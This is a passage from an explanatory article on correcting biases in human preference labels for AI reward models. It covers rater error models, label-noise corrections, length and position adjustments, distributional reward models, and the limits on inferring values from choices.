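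Bose also tested anchoring on gpt-oss-120B. A suggested number had no effect on answers about facts the model had learned, but it almost completely determined answers about invented quantities. Relying on the suggestion may be sensible for invented quantities, because no other information was available.

These experiments used models as participants, not as judges of replies, so they are indirect evidence about rating. A score for tone or helpfulness has no known correct value, so it is more like an invented quantity than a known fact. An AI judge given a suggested score may therefore rely on it heavily. Developers can test this by giving the judge the same reply with a high suggested score, a low one and none. They can avoid the problem by leaving earlier scores and other judges' verdicts out of the judge's instructions.

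## Corrections made in the statistical model

Developers often work with labels that other people collected, so they can't change the rating screen or the instructions. They can still change the model they fit to the labels. Every correction of this kind adds an assumption about how raters go wrong, and it helps only to the extent that the assumption is true.

### Error rates for each rater

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model instead estimates a table of error rates for each rater. One rater might miss 5% of harmful replies and call 30% of harmless ones harmful. Bayes' rule then turns a set of labels into a probability for each possible true label:

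P(true label is k, given all labels) ∝ share of items with true label k × product over raters of P(rater's label, given true label k)

Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and a rater who is right 95% of the time calls a reply harmful while two raters who are right 60% of the time call it harmless. The odds that it is harmful are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to one, even though the majority chose "harmless".

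The developer can estimate the error rates without knowing the true labels. An algorithm called expectation maximization starts with a guess at those labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each rater departs from it. It uses those error rates to improve the guess and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so the starting guess matters.

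Ibrahim and colleagues compare the model with a majority vote on three sets of labels from crowd workers. The model reduced the error rate from 21.3% to 12.0% for bird photographs, from 10.3% to 7.3% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 34.9% to 30.0% for judging whether documents are relevant to a topic.

The model assumes that every item has one true label and that raters err independently. Preferences between replies can break both assumptions. If a consistent minority prefers short replies, the model treats those raters as inaccurate and gives them less weight. If nearly everyone is biased toward long replies, the model treats their shared choice as the true label and discounts the few raters who don't share the bias.

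For preference labels, a developer can combine the Bradley–Terry model with an accuracy w for each rater, the probability of marking the reply that is really better:

P(rater marks A) = w × P(A over B) + (1 − w) × P(B over A)

A rater with a w of 0.5 is choosing at random, and that rater's labels no longer affect the scores.

### Errors that depend on earlier labels or on a group

One extension of the Dawid–Skene model lets a rater's label depend on that rater's previous label as well as on the truth. Suppose a rater labels 90% of offensive tweets "offensive" regardless of the previous label, but mislabels 5% of inoffensive tweets after an "inoffensive" label and 20% after an "offensive" one. An "offensive" label then multiplies the odds that the tweet is offensive by 18 if the previous label was "inoffensive" and by 4.5 if it was "offensive".

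This works like the choice-trace model with a memory of one label, but it needs a lot of data because, with five possible labels, each rater's table grows from 25 probabilities to 125.

Another extension lets the true label depend on the previous true label, which is useful for text because certain kinds of word tend to follow one another. In three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues report, a version of it beat the ordinary model by only 0.01 to 0.02 in F1 score. Those gains come from patterns in the text, so they are not evidence that such models correct habit. But a developer who wants to measure habit still needs this term, because without it a run of similar items can look like a rater repeating the same answer out of habit.

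A third extension places raters in groups that each have one shared reading of an item. That reading may be wrong, and the members' labels depend on it instead of directly on the truth. Suppose eight raters with the same training call a reply safe and three unconnected raters call it harmful. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and half of all replies are harmful. The ordinary model gives odds of 1,024 to one that the reply is safe. If the eight only repeat one shared reading, they count as a single vote, and the odds become 16 to one that the reply is harmful.

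The developer finds the groups by looking for raters whose labels are unusually similar. Ibrahim and colleagues show that this improves accuracy, but only on simulated data with 80 raters in four groups. Real raters may also give similar labels because they have similar tastes. If all the raters had the same training, there is no second group to reveal their shared mistakes.

### Training that allows for flipped labels

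A simpler correction gives all raters the same chance ε of marking the wrong reply:

P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) × P(A over B) + ε × P(B over A)

Solving for P(A over B) corrects for random errors, which pull the observed rate toward 50%. If raters mark A in 74% of comparisons and the error rate ε is 20%, the rate without errors is (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4), or 90%.

The result depends heavily on ε. If ε were 10%, the corrected rate would be 80%, and if it were 25%, the corrected rate would be 98%. Developers can't determine ε from the labels on a single pair, because 74% could also be the true rate. They can estimate it from pairs with an obvious answer, where almost any disagreement is a mistake.

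As long as ε is below one half, the correction widens A's lead but never changes which reply is ahead, so it cannot fix a shared bias that has already reversed the order. It does make training less sensitive to slips, because it limits how much one label can add to the loss. With ε at 20%, that limit is 1.61, the negative logarithm of 0.2, whereas the usual loss has no limit when a label contradicts a very confident score.

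Developers who use direct preference optimization can correct the loss itself:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss the unflipped labels would have produced. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early work on noisy labels in this method but still list modelling preference noise as an open problem.

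### Subtracting the effect of length or position

A nuisance term is a part of the model that the developer estimates and then discards. To correct for length and position, the developer fits:

log-odds of choosing A = (u_A − u_B) + b × (length of A − length of B) + c × side

Here "side" is +1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. After fitting, the developer keeps the utilities as scores and drops the other two terms. Correcting for position is fairly safe, because hardly anyone cares which side a good reply is on, and random placement keeps position unrelated to quality. Correcting for length is harder, because a longer reply may contain more of what people want.

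Suppose experts select pairs of equally accurate replies in which one reply is 100 words longer. Raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, so b is 0.41 per 100 words. In a new pair, reply B is 200 words longer than reply A, and raters choose B 60% of the time. B's score is therefore 0.41 higher than A's, but length alone would put it 0.81 higher. Subtracting the effect of length puts A ahead by 0.41, so the developer concludes that raters would choose A 60% of the time if length did not sway them.

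That is correct if the extra words in the experts' pairs were padding. But the experts matched the replies only on accuracy, and the longer ones may have included examples that readers wanted.

| What the length effect consists of | Lead that raters' real preferences would give | Lead after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| A bias toward long replies | A by 0.41 | A by 0.41 |
| Half bias, half a real preference for detail | None | A by 0.41 |
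| A real preference for detail | B by 0.41 | A by 0.41 |

The labels are the same in all three cases, so a better fit would not help. The developer needs other pairs, in which some long replies add only padding and others add only useful detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues provide some of these pairs, with replies rewritten to be longer but add little content. People mostly rejected the longer versions, so a positive length effect in ordinary labels may partly reflect a wish for detail.

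A single length term also hides differences between people. If half of the raters prefer longer responses and the other half prefer shorter ones equally strongly, b is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect.

### Adding examples that break the pattern

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove such effects with extra training data. They took pairs of replies in which neither had a feature such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. They kept the original winner marked as better and trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons.

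On average, the reward models contradicted most people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The share fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

The correction made the reward models disagree with people's choices more often on two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the models had chosen lists about as often as people did, so there was little bias to remove. The method adds the feature only to losing replies, which teaches the reward model to penalize that feature whether or not people dislike it. Developers should first check that a bias exists, using pairs that people have judged.

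### Models that keep raters apart

A personalised reward model gives each rater a separate utility for the same reply:

utility for rater r = shared utility + rater r's weights × features of the reply

If length raises one rater's log-odds by 0.8 and lowers another's by 0.8, the model can learn a separate weight for each rater instead of averaging the two to zero. Jury learning (2022) similarly predicts how each rater would label an item. The developer then decides whose predicted labels count, for instance by giving half the seats on a "jury" to members of the group a joke is about.

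These methods assume that a pattern in a rater's choices reflects a lasting taste. If a rater habitually chooses replies with medical disclaimers, the model will learn that habit as part of the person's preferences. Zhang and colleagues also point out that earlier work in this area relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers decided what people disagreed about and how often.

The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to spot divisive replies are distributional reward models, which do not identify individual raters. They give each reply an average score μ and a spread σ in people's opinions. The difference between the scores for replies A and B then follows a bell curve:

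average difference = μ_A − μ_B

variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for raters judging similar replies alike. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose A leads by 0.5 on average and ρ is zero. If both spreads are 1, about 24% of raters strongly prefer A and 8% strongly prefer B. If both spreads are 0.3, only about 1% strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B.

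Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an earlier version that treats the two scores as independent and learns only from which reply won. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it predicted 53% of individual choices correctly on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. Their own version, which also learns from ties and the strength of preferences, reached 66% and 68%. It was also better at identifying divisive pairs on MultiPref, but hardly better on HelpSteer2. A third model, which predicted how many people would give each score from 1 to 5, identified divisive pairs best on HelpSteer2.

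The researchers used this third model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge compares chatbots. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the reply that complied. A developer could remove such prompts from the test. But the spread does not show whether people hold opposing views or keep changing their minds.

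Developers can also give the reward model the circumstances of the rating as an input. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback as depending on the state of the person, the interface and the AI system. A reward model that receives the rater's role could score a joke separately for policy reviewers and ordinary users, instead of averaging across the two roles. The developer would still have to choose which role's scores to train on.

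### Models of biased choosers

Instead of adding general noise, a developer can describe how a particular bias produces a choice. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated raters for this purpose. The raters compare short clips of robots:

log-odds of choosing clip A = sharpness × (weighted reward of A − weighted reward of B)

weighted reward = sum over steps of γ^(steps before the end) × reward at that step

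Low sharpness makes the rater's choices more random. A γ below 1 makes the rater short-sighted, so the end of the clip counts most. With a γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as one at the end, so a perfectly sharp rater would prefer a clip that earns 2 points at the end to one that earns 5 points ten steps earlier. Other simulated raters reverse 10% of their choices, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or call similar clips equal.

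Lee and colleagues used simulated raters to test two leading training methods, neither of which was given information about the rater's bias. Both often did badly when labels could be wrong. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, raters who skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than raters who always picked the better clip. The simulations show which errors harm training, but they don't include habit, anchoring or conformity, and each rater has only one weakness.

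KTO, a training method from 2024, borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. It learns from single replies that people marked as good or bad, such as thumbs ratings:

value of a liked reply = λ_liked × logistic(a × (r − z))

value of a disliked reply = λ_disliked × logistic(a × (z − r))

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of writing the reply to the starting model's. The reference point z is the trained model's average drift from the starting model. Training raises the values, which level off far from z at a rate set by a. As a result, a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned has little influence. This limits the effect of slips, but also of correct labels that are hard for the model to fit.

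KTO is better described as a training goal inspired by prospect theory than as a model of how raters produce labels, because it does not estimate a rater's biases. The developer sets the two λ weights, and no rater sees the drift that acts as the reference point.

A wrong model of a bias can be worse than no model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an AI that assumes people care too much about immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

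With a correct model of a person's bias, the bias can become useful evidence of what they value. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a hole moves away from it whatever the rewards on either side are worth, so an observer can't tell from the move which reward they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can tell which one they value more.

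### What choices cannot reveal

All these corrections depend on assumptions about the rater, and no amount of observed behaviour can make such assumptions unnecessary. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this with a simple model:

choices = planner(values)

The planner is everything that turns a person's values into choices, including skill, bias and habit. An observer sees only the choices and has to work out both of the other parts. Suppose a rater always picks the longer reply. Three explanations fit perfectly:

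| Rater | Values | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Likes length | Picks the reply with the higher value |
| Anti-rational | Dislikes length | Picks the reply with the lower value |
| Creature of habit | None | Picks the longer reply regardless of values |

The proof generalises the last row. For any values, one can define a planner that ignores them and always returns the observed choices. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They add, citing an earlier theorem, that an AI acting without any assumptions about the person's values can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible behaviour.

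When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values. The anti-rational explanation is about as short as the rational one, since it only reverses the planner and the values. The habit explanation needs little more than a list of the choices, which any correct explanation must reproduce anyway.

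A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, and the argument about simplicity also assumes a reasonable programming language, but the basic result doesn't depend on either.

In rating, the third explanation is a real possibility as well as a mathematical one. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward function may not exist when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. Someone who gives non-attitudes makes choices that have no values behind them. A developer who wants to train an AI on people's values needs to distinguish these choices from ones that reflect values, unlike a developer who only wants to predict labels.

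### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. The statistical corrections already contain such assumptions. The Dawid–Skene model would fit the labels equally well with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped throughout and most raters counted as wrong, so developers assume that raters are usually right. They also assume that raters flip fewer than half of their labels and that nobody values a reply for being shown on the left.

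Extra data can tell us more once we make an assumption. In the outcome test for habit, a rater's keeping to the old rule is evidence of habit only if we assume that they want the money for following the new one. Hidden repeats show how random a rater's choices are, but a perfectly consistent rater still fits all three explanations. Pairs with an answer that everyone accepts are more informative, because the developer already knows what a rater should choose and can attribute errors to the planner.

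Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win, and expect to because only one unlikely hand beats hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he has been playing so confidently. If Alice were a computer program, we could check its code to see whether it calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided its variables mean what their names suggest. We can't check raters' reasoning this way, and Wu's swapped choices showed that their explanations can be unreliable.

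People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and one person's judgment can change with the order of the questions, so asking raters when they were biased would bring back some of the same problems.

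### Learning a bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn people's biases instead of having a developer specify them. They simulated twelve people who moved around a grid toward rewards. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or too cautious. Half of the twelve also chose somewhat randomly. The researchers assumed that each person had the same bias in every task. They also assumed either that the AI knew what the person valued in most of the tasks or that the person was close to rational.

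They measured how much of the available reward an agent could earn by acting on the values it had inferred.

| What the AI assumed | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| Everyone is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Everyone is rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Bias learned, with known values in most tasks | 89.5% |
| Bias learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Bias learned, without either assumption | 2.6% |

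The last row illustrates the limit. With 8,000 examples but no assumption about what people wanted or how well they chose, the AI learned almost nothing useful.

Learning a bias required a neural network that only approximates planning. When the person was perfectly rational, the network earned 86.9% of the reward if it was given the values in most tasks, while an exact planner earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

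Their full results are more favorable to learning than that. The exact planner did better for all six people without noise, including the biased ones. But for five of the six noisy people it did worse than the network with known values, apparently because it did not allow for noise. It averaged only 71.9% for the noisy people. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten both, but the researchers did not report one.

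The version of this idea with known values is the easiest to apply to rating. A developer could use pairs with an agreed answer to learn how raters go wrong, then correct the raters' other labels. This works only if the bias stays the same. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a rater may overvalue length in medical answers but not in poems. Pairs with an agreed answer are also scarcest for questions of taste and morality.

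### How the corrections compare

The table compares these methods with remedies developers can use while collecting ratings. Most entries are inferences from how each method works, because few experiments have tested a correction against a bias with a known cause.

| Correction | Made-up answers | Habit | Anchoring | Conformity | Role effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error rates | Reduces the weight of random raters | Only if the model includes earlier labels | No, if everyone saw the same suggestion | Only with groups, some of them independent | No; may treat a minority role as error |
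| Flipped-label training | Restores leads that random answers shrank | No | No | No | No |
| Nuisance terms | Removes the pull of a known cue, perhaps with real taste | Removes a habit of choosing one side | Yes, if suggestions varied at random | Yes, if visible votes varied at random | Yes, if the same raters worked in several roles |
| Individual or distributional models | Shows varied opinions but not their cause | Learns it as taste | Learns it as taste | Hides it, because opinions look uniform | Yes, if the role is an input |
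| Models of biased choosers | Partly, through random choice | Yes, with a choice trace and known values | Only with a tested model of the pull | Only with a record of what raters saw | Only with a record of the role |
| "No preference" option | Yes, if raters use it | No | No | No | No |
| Random order and position | Cancels the pull of position | Cancels a habit of choosing one side | Stops earlier items from pulling everyone the same way | No | No |
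| First judgment before any suggestion | No | No | Yes, for the first answer | Yes, if it also comes before others' votes | No |
| Hidden repeats | Detects random answers | Only if something relevant changes | Only if the suggestion changes | Only if the visible votes change | Only if the role changes |
| Questions that state the role | Partly, by giving raters a standard | No | No | No | Makes the role explicit but does not remove it |
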